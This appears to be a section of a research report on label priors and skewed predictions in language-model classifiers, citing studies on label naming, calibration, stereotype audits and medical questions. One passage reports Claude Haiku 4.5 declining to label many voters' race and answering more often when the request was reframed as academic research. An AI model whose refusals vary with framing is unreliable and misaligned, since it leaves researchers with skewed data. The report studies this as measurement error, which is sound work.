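A user can change the label prior by renaming the labels, without modifying the model. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-shot Classification*, showed this on nine datasets for classifying whether a text supports or opposes something. They replaced the label names with synonyms, such as "pro" and "con" or "endorse" and "deny", and kept the texts and the rest of the prompt the same. They scored the results by macro-F1, the average across labels of a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of a label's predictions that are right).

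Scores for the best and worst label names differed by more than 0.1 on every dataset for all three models. For Llama 3.1 8B on one two-label dataset, scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.91 depending on the names. A model that always gives the same answer on an evenly split two-label test scores 0.33. Some names made a model give one answer almost every time. Google's Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" to everything on one dataset when the options were "support", "deny" and "neither". Llama 3.1 overused "supportive" when the alternative was "opposed", and that pair gave its worst results on seven of the nine datasets.

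Changing the order of the labels usually made little difference, but it could lower the score of a good set of label names by more than 0.2. Longer names such as "agree with the claim" had little effect on average. The best names varied between models and datasets, so Li and colleagues could not recommend one neutral set. A prior measured with one set of names may therefore not hold for another, even when the categories are the same.

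A label's length can affect its probability when labels consist of several tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it or leaves it unchanged. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this effect of length as a separate source of label bias and proposes a correction based on the entire label.

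The subject matter of a task can also bias the answer. Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust are LLMs to In-context Majority Label Bias?*, give the example of a model that sorts medical descriptions into "sick" and "healthy" and may lean towards "sick" because medical words are associated with illness. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found this kind of bias in an older model, GPT-J, on a test for hateful tweets. Estimating the bias from random English words did not remove it effectively, but random words from the tweets worked better. On sentiment tasks, a correction that used "N/A" as the blank item left the model leaning towards "positive". A researcher who measures a prior with blank items therefore has to try several kinds.

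Solved examples in the prompt also influence the preference. *Calibrate Before Use* found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared near the end of the prompt and labels that were common among the examples. The second tendency, called the majority-label effect, is reasonable when the mix of labels in the examples matches the base rate. But people often pick examples for convenience, and then the mix doesn't indicate how common each label will be among the items to be classified.

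For two yes-or-no tasks, Gupta and colleagues tried 11 mixes of example labels, from no "yes" examples to only "yes" examples, and counted how many kept a model's score within 10% of its best. Falcon-40B, the largest model they tested, stayed within that range for 10 mixes on one task and all 11 on the other, but for only 8 of 15 on a task with three labels. These prompts included a written instruction, and without one the counts fell to 6, 8 and 5. Larger models were generally more stable. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that the majority-label effect shrinks with size and instruction tuning, but it tested only a two-label task, and robustness with two labels may not carry over to tasks with more.

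### The output layer

The last step in a language model compares vectors, which are lists of numbers. The model condenses the prompt into one vector, h, and each word in its vocabulary has its own vector, w. The model scores each word by taking the dot product w · h, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The word with the highest score gets the highest probability.

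Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that some words can never win this comparison. If the word vectors were points on a flat surface, a rubber band stretched around them would enclose their convex hull. Any point inside the hull is a weighted average of points on the edge, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so no prompt can give the inside word a higher score than every word on the edge.

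The blog post *Does Your Language Model Have "Unpredictable Words"?* (苏剑林, 2022) gives a small example. Four words have the vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a fifth has (1, 1), halfway between the first and the third. If h is (3, 1), the five scores are 5, 7, 3, 1 and 4. For any h, the fifth word's score is the average of the first and third words' scores, which here are 5 and 3. Its probability can never exceed 20%, which it reaches when all five words tie.

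This would be the strictest form of exclusion, because no evidence in an item could overcome it. A fixed bonus could overcome it, and some models add a constant to each word's score. With a bonus of 1, the fifth word wins whenever both entries of h are between −1 and 1.

Demeter and colleagues looked for the effect in small language models trained on Wikipedia text. They used an approximate method to identify words inside the hull, then recorded the highest probability that each of the top 500 such words ever reached. In one type of model, the average was 0.4% when the vectors had 50 entries, 8.6% with 100 and 40.0% with 200. For the top 500 words not identified as inside the hull, the average was between 77% and 97%. The effect was large in the smallest models but shrank quickly as the vectors grew.

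In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test for impossible words that also accounts for the added constants. They found none in seven widely used language models, including GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had impossible words, but nearly all of those words were single characters or garbled fragments that rarely occur. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more language models and found no impossible words.

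The problem is even less likely for a classifier that compares only the words in its label set. It takes at least three points to surround another on a flat surface, four in three dimensions, and one more for each further dimension. Twenty labels are far too few to surround one another in a model whose vectors have 1,000 entries, unless the vectors line up in an unusual way. If such a classifier never predicts one of its labels, the items and the prompt probably never produce an h that favours it. Grivas and colleagues suspect that training can leave some words in this position, where a suitable h exists but is very hard for the rest of the network to produce.

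## Which categories models over-predict and under-predict

A label prior matters to most users only when it changes the labels they receive. Studies of many models and tasks have found that models over-predict some categories and under-predict others, but no type of category is over-predicted in every case. One model may over-predict a category that another under-predicts, even when both get the same prompt.

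### How uneven the labels are

In the broadest survey, Reif and Schwartz tested Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning, on 279 English tasks. The prompts contained 0 to 16 solved examples.

They measure how unevenly a model performs across labels with the relative standard deviation (RSD) of recall. This is the square root of the average squared gap between each category's recall and the overall accuracy, divided by the accuracy. RSD is 0 when every category has the same recall, and 1 when a model gives the same answer to every item in an evenly split two-label test. The 1,000-item example from the first section, where the model never predicts C, has an RSD of 0.58.

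With two solved examples or none, the Llama-2 models had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the versions without instruction tuning averaged about 0.9. Eight examples lowered the average to about 0.4, and adding more barely reduced it further. The other model families showed similar trends. For comparison, Lin and You's test, in which a model missed most technology stories, has an RSD of 0.44.

Reif and Schwartz also measure the probabilities directly. To get their BiasScore, they average a model's label probabilities over a set of items, with equal weight for each true category, and calculate how much probability would have to move to make the average even. An average of 75% "yes" and 25% "no" gives a BiasScore of 0.25, about the highest value they report for prompts without examples. The best combination of model and prompt reached about 0.05.

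They then tried several corrections. Estimating the prior from blank items such as "N/A" hardly improved performance and made the instruction-tuned models more uneven. Using random words from the task's texts worked better, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models with eight or more solved examples. Fine-tuning on 16 labelled items lowered RSD in every setting but left it fairly high. Their own method removes each solved example from the prompt in turn, asks the model to label it, and estimates the prior from the answers. With 8 or 16 examples, it left less bias than the other methods, but they call the remaining RSD "considerable".

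The choice of solved examples had a large effect. For one Llama-2 model, Reif and Schwartz tried five sets of eight examples on every task. The average RSD was 0.35 when they picked the set with the lowest RSD for each task, and 1.10 when they picked the set with the highest. The mix of labels among the examples mattered much less. On two-label tasks, it had little effect unless one label had only one example or none.

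RSD shows how uneven a model's recall is but not which labels it favours. *RBCorr* provides some of this information for 12 newer models, using ten datasets in which each answer is correct equally often. The models leaned moderately towards "No" on yes-or-no questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with answers numbered 0, 1 and 2, they leaned strongly towards 1, and Llama 3.1 8B never answered 2. They spread their answers more evenly on four-option exam questions.

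The skew also depended on the exact setup. *RBCorr* estimated a correction for one setup, applied it to another, and counted the transfer as a success if the correction kept at least 80% of its benefit. Transfers to a new dataset succeeded 22% of the time, and transfers to a new model or a new prompt only 10% of the time. A list of the labels that language models prefer would therefore be of little use unless it specified the model, task and prompt wording.

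### Opposite errors on the same task

Harmful content is the clearest case of models erring in opposite directions. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on six sets of tweets, one each for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. The table shows the models' errors on hate speech and offensive language when given a plain instruction.

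| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr rarely labelled tweets offensive and missed almost three quarters of the offensive ones. In the other test, Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled more than half of the harmless tweets as hate speech.

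One possible explanation is later training. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes earlier work in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML under-predicted abuse while Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 over-predicted it. The earlier researchers attributed the under-prediction to mostly harmless training data and the over-prediction to safety training that rewards caution. Zephyr fits this explanation poorly because its developers tuned it heavily on preference data, which rank some answers above others, yet it still avoided the harmful labels. But preference data need not reward caution about harm, so the explanation may hold for some kinds of tuning. Kotte's three models also differ in their base model and data, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

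Commercial chat models can diverge in the same way. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude label Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the comments using the same instructions. The table gives predicted-share ratios, with the human count as the true frequency.

| Category | Human count | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
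|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: other | 291 | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
| Topic: national | 96 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.99 |
| Sentiment: neutral | 316 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment: negative | 90 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 2.57 |
| Hateful | 46 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok overused "other" and "neutral" and labelled few comments as hateful or sarcastic. Their instructions were to choose "other", "neutral" or "no" when unsure, and Pramanik and colleagues blame this rule for the skew. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Claude was given it too and used "other" and "neutral" much less often than the human labellers did.

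Claude called 33 comments sarcastic and people called 35 sarcastic, a ratio of 0.94. This ratio compares only totals, so the two sets of comments may barely overlap. On a larger shared sample, the four models' agreement about sarcasm was no better than chance.

### Errors in estimates of how common something is

Errors like these also distort counts. If p is the true share of hateful tweets, m the fraction of them that a model misses and f the fraction of harmless tweets that it flags, then

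reported share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

In Kotte's hate speech test, 43.0% of the tweets were hateful. Mistral labelled 75.2% hateful and Qwen2.5 70.6%, so a researcher using either model would greatly overestimate the share of hateful tweets. Zephyr labelled exactly 43.0% hateful. It found 68.4% of the hateful tweets, or 29.4% of the whole test, and wrongly flagged another 13.6%, as many as it missed. Zephyr also had the best macro-F1 of the three on this task, so neither comparing the predicted share with the true share nor comparing macro-F1 scores would have revealed how many tweets it mislabelled.

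That match depends on the share of tweets that are hateful. If Zephyr kept the same error rates on a set of tweets of which 10% were hateful, the formula gives a reported share of about 28%. A researcher using Zephyr to track a fall in hate speech from 43% to 10% would measure a fall from 43% to 28%, less than half the real change. With Mistral's error rates, the reported share would fall from 75% to 64%.

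On abortion, all three models underused the label "against" and overused "none", the label for tweets that take no side. People had labelled 67.5% of the 280 tweets "against", but Zephyr gave that label to only 27.9% and the other two models to 43.9% each. A preference for common labels cannot explain why the models underused "against", since it was by far the most common human label.

Kotte also tried a prompt that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a labelling function, and one that allowed brief reasoning before the answer. Mistral's estimate of the "against" share ranged from 37.1% with the safety prompt to 53.9% with the reasoning prompt. No prompt corrected the errors across models and tasks, and none brought any model within 13 points of the true "against" share. The stance result comes from one topic on one platform, and Kotte does not claim that it holds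 for politics in general.

### Rare categories and vague ones

Rare categories are an obvious place to look for under-prediction. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) had two Qwen2.5 models label texts, then trained RoBERTa, a smaller classifier, on those labels. They compared it with a RoBERTa trained on human labels and tested all classifiers on human-labeled texts.

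The source of the labels changed accuracy by less than one point on film reviews, which were split evenly between positive and negative. On a set of tweets containing hate speech and offensive language, where the categories were very uneven in size, using labels from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced accuracy from 91.1% to 83.9% and macro-F1 from 75.2 to 56.5 out of 100. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the Qwen models and the classifiers trained on their labels did worse on the rarer categories. They don't report recall for each category, so the size of the effect on any one category is unknown.

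More labels from the same model may not help, because they repeat its mistakes. Lu and Smith found that classifiers trained on Qwen's labels stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. On the uneven tweet set, replacing the labels Qwen was least certain about with human labels raised macro-F1 only to 61.4, while replacing those that changed when the examples in the prompt changed raised it to 74.1.

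Such a classifier can appear to do well, as Pramanik and colleagues' data show. Their chat models labelled 96.4% of all comments as not sarcastic. The best classifiers trained on those labels reached 96% accuracy on sarcasm when scored against the chat models' own labels, about what they would have reached by always answering "no".

A study of Luxembourgish shows that rarity does not fully explain which categories models over-predict and under-predict. Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026), in *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, asked models to find five kinds of opinion about language in 1,524 sentences from news comments. These include "identity", which ties the language to the nation, and "responsibility", which blames someone for the language's decline. They report precision and recall for each label, and dividing recall by precision gives the predicted-share ratio.

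| Label | Human count | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Magistral | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 49 | 0.72 | 1.56 | 2.83 | 1.35 |
| Belonging | 63 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Vitality | 72 | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 2.25 |
| Responsibility | 121 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Recognition | 125 | 1.27 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| None | 1,094 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.93 |

"Identity" is the rarest label, yet three of the four models over-predicted it, and Magistral predicted it almost three times too often. All four under-predicted "responsibility", which is more than twice as common. Milano and colleagues summarise that the models predicted "responsibility" and "recognition" too rarely and the other three opinions too often. This is true of Qwen3 but not of GPT-5, which over-predicted "recognition" and under-predicted "identity".

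Part of the skew may come from the prompt, which described words like "our" as signals of "identity" when they refer to the national group. The models often cited such words when they wrongly chose that label. Such a preference depends on the item's wording, so it is not a label prior.

Other studies suggest that a category's meaning also matters. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) tested three models on evaluative language. The models found 84% to 90% of expressions of feeling but only 16% to 22% of judgements about people's conduct. Judging from the reported scores, they used the feeling label about 1.4 times as often as it applied, and the judgement label about a third as often as it applied. All three models may have erred in the same way because feelings often come with obvious words, while a judgement of someone's conduct can be implicit.

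Models also have trouble with catch-all categories. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) matched passages from online platforms' terms of service to categories of banned content. The classifier wrongly assigned a category 65 times, and 23 of those assignments were to "other" violations. Its accuracy was 94.0%, but only 3.8% of the possible matches were real, so a program that never assigned a category would have scored 96.2%. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama and Gemma used the same written definitions and both did worst on "other". The researchers take this as a sign of a shared source of error, which might be the definitions, the documents or the human labels.

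### Disputed labels and newer models

All these figures treat the human labels as correct. The two experts who labelled the Luxembourgish comments agreed on 78% of sentences before discussing their differences. One sentence urged people to use more Luxembourgish words in place of German and French ones. The experts settled on "recognition", which covers the status of languages, but GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 chose "vitality", which covers threats to the language. The prompt listed the use of foreign words as such a threat, so their answer was at least reasonable. When experts disagree this often, some apparent over-prediction is a different reading of the categories.

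The evidence on newer models is thin. Reif and Schwartz left out very large models, and Kotte's three are small. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade 500 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel caught 93.4% of the major errors the study's author had marked, but only 72.6% of the errors it called major were major by the author's standard. It reported about 1.3 major errors for each one the author found, and it also reported too many minor errors. Because the comparison relies on one person's labels, it is hard to tell whether the models overused the error labels or just graded more strictly. Still, the result suggests that stronger models can also use labels unevenly.

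### When the model gives no label

A model can also under-predict a category by declining to answer. *Who Gets Counted?* gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is on record, and asked for each person's likely race. Among voters who had reported being White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, 89.3% of Haiku's labels were correct, but it labelled only half of these voters. For the other half, it mostly refused or answered "Unknown".

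Haiku's accuracy depended partly on which voters it skipped. The specialised program pyethnicity was right 78.5% of the time across all these voters, but 90.0% of the time on the ones Haiku labelled. When pyethnicity labelled only the half of voters for whom its confidence was highest, it was right 94.1% of the time.

Haiku also left some groups unlabelled more often than others. It gave no label to 75% of Black voters and 68% of White voters, compared with 29% of Asian and 18% of Hispanic voters. It also mislabelled about a third of the Black voters it labelled. As a result, Black voters made up 9.7% of its labels, compared with 25% of the sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled about 90% of voters and still put the Black share at about 16%, so refusals are not the only cause of the undercount.

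The wording of the request changed how often Haiku answered. In a test on 200 voters, presenting the task as academic research raised the share it labelled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on those voters fell from 80% to 61%. Asking about "ethnic or cultural background" instead cut the share to 1%.

These errors distort comparisons between groups. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Haiku's labels gave a gap of about 34 points, because wrong labels mix the groups and make them look more alike. Every other tool in the study gave an even smaller gap.

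For age, the error went the other way. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but by Haiku's labels the difference was 10.3 years. Leaving out the voters Haiku didn't label accounted for 4.4 of the 6 extra years. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters overall. Reweighting the labelled voters by race cannot fix this, because the older Black voters are still missing.

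Filling in missing labels with pyethnicity's predictions brought the estimated age difference to within about 0.1 years of the truth. But it made the estimate of the party gap worse, lowering it from about 34 points to 27, because some of the added labels were wrong. A method called BIRDiE came closest on the party gap. It estimates party registration by race from each voter's race probabilities, without assigning individual labels. Using probabilities based on surname and county, it put the gap at 54.1 points.

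## Uneven confidence behind similar accuracy

The skews in the previous section were visible in the labels. A model can also divide its probability unevenly while its labels look fine, which only shows up in the probabilities themselves. Whether this unevenness counts as a skew depends on what the probabilities are supposed to represent.

### What an output probability can stand for

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a language model has to complete a sentence about the next toss. The right probability for "heads" depends on the model's task. If the task is to continue text as people write it, the probability should match how often writers put "heads" there, which may be more than 70%. If the task is to guess right as often as possible, it should be 100%, as in the earlier calculation about reinforcement learning. If the task is to report the chance of the event, it should be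 70%. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, call these the completion, response and event distributions, and argue that many studies confuse them.

Calibration, the standard this report has used so far, applies to the event distribution. Researchers who call a model overconfident because it gives "heads" 99% may be judging a guess as if it were a forecast. On this view, a tiny probability for the second-best label may be poor evidence of how well that label fits. Wagner and Abend think asking a model to state the probabilities is the only common method meant to estimate the event distribution, although the order of the options can bias the stated figures too.

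The objection is weaker for models like Jev, whose maker says it trained the model's probabilities to be calibrated. It is also weaker when a researcher compares two matched items, such as the same sentence with "his" and with "her", where the pronoun doesn't affect the answer. The model should give the right answer the same probability in both sentences if it is forecasting, and nearly 100% in both if it is guessing. A gap could be justified only under the completion reading, since people may write one sentence more often than the other. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from matched comparisons.

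### Perfect scores with uneven confidence

The clearest demonstration is the number-comparison test in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*. Four models picked the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time, but chose more decisively when one number had more digits than the other. The comparison controls for the ratio between the numbers. For example, 9 and 12 have the same ratio as 12 and 16, but only the first pair crosses from one digit to two.

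Llama 3 8B's raw score for the right answer was, on average, 8.39 higher than for the wrong one in pairs that crossed and 7.77 higher in pairs that did not. These gaps correspond to odds of about 4,400 to 1 and 2,400 to 1, or probabilities of 99.98% and 99.96%. The effect is statistically reliable in all four models but too small for users to notice.

The study links the effect to how people write numbers. The models' internal representations changed sharply between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, but not around 15 or where temperatures go from cold to hot. Only two of the five instruction-tuned models could reliably sort numbers by digit count when asked, so a model's confidence can depend on a category it cannot reliably identify. The effect also does not require high accuracy. A version of Llama 3 without instruction tuning chose by position and was right about half the time, but it was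 still more decisive about pairs that crossed a digit-count boundary.

### Reading the chosen answer and the probability mass

Larger differences appear in questions about people. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audited twelve models, including Jev and several others built for fast classification. These "decision models" take a text, a question and a list of options, and return one option, usually with a probability for each. The audit covered 1,638,000 decisions on three tests of social stereotypes.

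In the largest test, BBQ, many questions have no answer in the text. One text describes a neighbourhood divided into a rich part and a poor part, and the question is who takes drugs there. The model can choose "rich people", "poor people" or "Can't answer", and only the last is correct. Jev gave "Can't answer" a probability of 1.0, while a model called Clef-flash gave "poor people" 0.95.

The "swap" step asks each question twice, with the first two options exchanged, to tell whether a model is responding to an option's content or its position. Jev changed its answer on at most 2.1% of items in any category, and a small Qwen model on up to 72.6%. Another test, which asks whether the first of two sentences is more stereotypical than the second, shows why swapping matters. Qwen3.5-9B picked out the stereotypical sentence with a probability of 1.000 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second,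 because the model answered "yes" to nearly everything. Its average of 0.503 looks neutral but results from an extreme prior toward "yes". OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 0.826 and 0.807 in the two orders, so it was responding to the content of the sentences.

The "replicate" step reruns the same items in a different order or with a different batch size. Rerunning them changed only about 0.5% of the decisions, so random variation cannot explain most of the changes that followed a swap.

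The last step, "read the mass", compares bias in the chosen answers with bias in the probabilities. On questions with no answer in the text, the standard score is

score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of answers that follow the stereotype, among those that name a group. "Can't answer" is the correct choice, so a model that chooses it often has high accuracy and a score near zero. Jev chose it on 99.5% of these questions. Even if all its other answers had followed the stereotype, its overall score could not have exceeded 0.5 out of 100.

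Mozo Quesada and colleagues then recalculated the score from probabilities instead of chosen answers. On a question about who speaks proper English, Jev gave "Can't answer" 0.64, "the judge" 0.36 and "the line cook" 0.00. The standard score treats this as a correct answer with no bias, but the probability given to the two people all went to one of them. Jev's score was higher by probability mass than by chosen answer in all eleven categories of stereotype. The largest difference was on age, where the score rose from 2.9 to about 7.6. The average difference was only 1.3 points, so the hidden bias was consistent but mostly small. (Jev reports its probabilities to two decimal places, which limits how precisely anyone can measure this.)

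Clef-flash differed in the opposite direction, scoring 59.6 by chosen answer and about 46 by probability mass on questions about disability. The first score counts only the top label, so it ignores the probability the model gave to the other group or to "Can't answer". Chosen answers can therefore understate or exaggerate a model's bias, depending on which option usually has the highest probability.

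The audit also fits the earlier account of evidence and prior. When the text settled the question, Clef, a larger relative of Clef-flash, was over 95% accurate, and its stereotype score on questions about rich and poor people was 4.1. When the text left the question open, that score was 36.9, so a test made up of clear cases would mostly miss the bias. This bias is not strictly a label prior, though, because it favors a kind of person rather than a fixed label.

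A common safeguard is to have a person review low-confidence decisions. In 79 of 82 comparisons, models were less confident on the items whose answers changed after a swap, so confidence was a good guide to instability. It was a poor guide to bias, however. For Clef and Clef-flash, answers above 0.7 confidence were more stereotyped than answers below 0.5 in 20 of 22 comparisons, so reviewing only low-confidence answers would have missed the more stereotyped ones. For Jev, less confident answers were more stereotyped in all eleven categories.

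### Scoring differences between groups

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, propose a measure that combines correctness and confidence. They use sentences such as "The doctor gave the nurse a gift since it's his birthday" and ask whom the pronoun refers to. The answer is the nurse, whether the pronoun is "his" or "her".

The measure converts a model's probabilities into a certainty between 0 (an even split) and 1 (no doubt), and makes it negative if the answer is wrong. The fairness score is 1 minus half the difference between the signed certainties for the two versions of the sentence. The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

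| Answer with "her" | Answer with "his" | Accuracy | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, 95% | Nurse, 95% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Nurse, 95% | Nurse, 60% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Nurse, 95% | Doctor, 60% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Nurse, 95% | Doctor, 95% | 50% | 0.22 |

The top two rows have the same accuracy but clearly different fairness scores. The middle two rows have nearly the same fairness score, even though the answer with "his" changes from right to wrong. This makes sense for software that draws its answers at random from the probabilities, because 60% and 40% are then not very different, but it makes less sense for a classifier that always returns the top label. A model that is wrong and equally unsure in both versions also gets a perfect fairness score of 1, so the score cannot replace accuracy.

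Wang and colleagues tested ten open models on 31,756 such sentences. Mistral-7B did poorly because it was highly confident in its wrong answers. A standard measure based only on error rates had not shown this.

*Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the same kind of test to many more groups. It combines gender with 25 descriptions of a person, covering attributes such as age, nationality and race, to produce 245,700 prompts. Across five models, confidence differed by as much as 40% between descriptions. The models were least certain about people with two disadvantaged identities in roles that went against the stereotype.

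Confidence also fell when the added words described a privileged group, so part of the drop comes from adding any description at all, perhaps because it makes the sentence less familiar. A drop for one group is evidence of a skew only if it is larger than the drop for a comparable group.

Differences like these can also appear when models answer factual questions. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found that models' confidence varied significantly between groups such as nationalities. They reduced the problem by accounting for the groups when recalibrating, which a single correction for all answers would not do.

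### How the grouping can change the result

Calibration within groups depends on how the researcher forms the groups. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) gave six open models sentences about people at work and compared the probabilities the models assigned to a male and a female pronoun. Human annotators had marked which pronoun matched the stereotype in each sentence. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with people's stereotypes, so a high score is not a sign of fairness.

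Sabir and colleagues measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration by this measure. The table shows the results for one set of sentences, WinoBias, grouped first by the annotators' label and then by the model's prediction.

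| Model | Agreement with annotators | ECE, labelled male | ECE, labelled female | ECE, predicted male | ECE, predicted female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 69% | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Falcon3 7B | 68% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 65% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

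All six models look much worse on female pronouns when the results are grouped by label, and Sabir and colleagues conclude that most models are less reliable for these pronouns. When the results are grouped by prediction instead, four of the six models look worse on male pronouns.

Grouping by the true label makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. In the earlier two-category example, the model with the correct prior was perfectly calibrated but right on only 46% of B items. Its confidence in the label it chose was never below 50%, because there were only two labels, so it would appear overconfident on those items. The label columns therefore partly measure recall. Gemma's figures are consistent with a model that confidently predicts the male pronoun almost every time, and that skew would also show up in ordinary recall.

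Sabir and colleagues fitted a standard correction to the models' probabilities on half of the sentences and tested it on the other half. Qwen's agreement with the annotators rose from 61.1% to 76.4%, which suggests that a tilt towards one pronoun was hiding information the model already had. Gemma's agreement rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%, so correcting its tilt revealed little such information.

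They also tested hostile sentences about LGBTQ people, such as one explaining why everyone hates a person. ECE was higher for "lesbian" than for "gay" in all six models (0.79 versus 0.12 for GPT-J). Low error on such sentences does not necessarily mean fair treatment, so these figures mainly show that calibration can differ greatly between related groups.

### Medical questions

Hospitals may use a model's confidence to decide which cases a doctor should check, so that confidence could affect care. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) took 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams and added a sentence about the patient, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or the same sentence with "heterosexual". The added sentence was not meant to affect the answer.

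Nine models each answered every question ten times, with the options reshuffled, and Testoni and Calixto calculated confidence from how well the answers agreed. They measured calibration by the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The table shows three of the models. Changes in accuracy and confidence are in percentage points, and changes in the Brier score are relative to the original score.

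| Model | Original accuracy | Sentence added | Accuracy | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | Heterosexual | −0.80 | −0.81 | −1.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | Homosexual | −1.35 | −1.27 | +6.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | Heterosexual | −1.40 | +0.14 | +9.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | Homosexual | −3.05 | −0.13 | +10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | Heterosexual | −1.74 | −0.95 | +13.6% |
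| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | Homosexual | −2.92 | −2.56 | +29.3% |

GPT-5.1 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between the two added sentences, but its Brier score did. Testoni and Calixto take this as evidence that identity cues can damage calibration even when accuracy barely changes.

The Brier score also gets worse when a model makes more mistakes. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.55 percentage points lower with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual". If the model had its usual confidence of about 93% in those extra wrong answers, they alone would raise the Brier score by about 0.005, roughly the whole difference between the two versions. This estimate is rough because the model is probably less confident than average in the answers that change, but it means the Brier score alone is not enough to establish a separate effect on calibration.

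The results for GPT-4.1-mini are more direct evidence. Its accuracy fell by about 3 points when "homosexual" was added, but its confidence hardly changed. A hospital relying on that confidence would have no warning of the extra errors.

When Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the case included the word "homosexual" and by 0.6 when it included "heterosexual". In one case, the model replaced a correct explanation of kidney failure, liver disease, with one involving HIV, which nothing in the case supported. Its confidence stayed high. The skew in this setting affected the answers as well as the confidence, and a doctor who checked only low-confidence cases would have missed this error.

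### Low confidence without missed items

Low confidence does not always mean that a model neglects a group. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on detecting hate speech in two datasets that record each annotator's gender and ethnicity. They measured how well each model predicted the labels from different groups of annotators, and how well its probabilities fitted those labels.

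Some models predicted minority annotators' labels comparatively well while being less certain about them. On one dataset, Olmo-7B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.48 overall and about 0.05 higher on labels from non-white men. Yet its measured uncertainty diverged from the overall pattern much more for non-white men than for white men (0.010 against 0.0005). Low confidence therefore does not always lead to missed labels.

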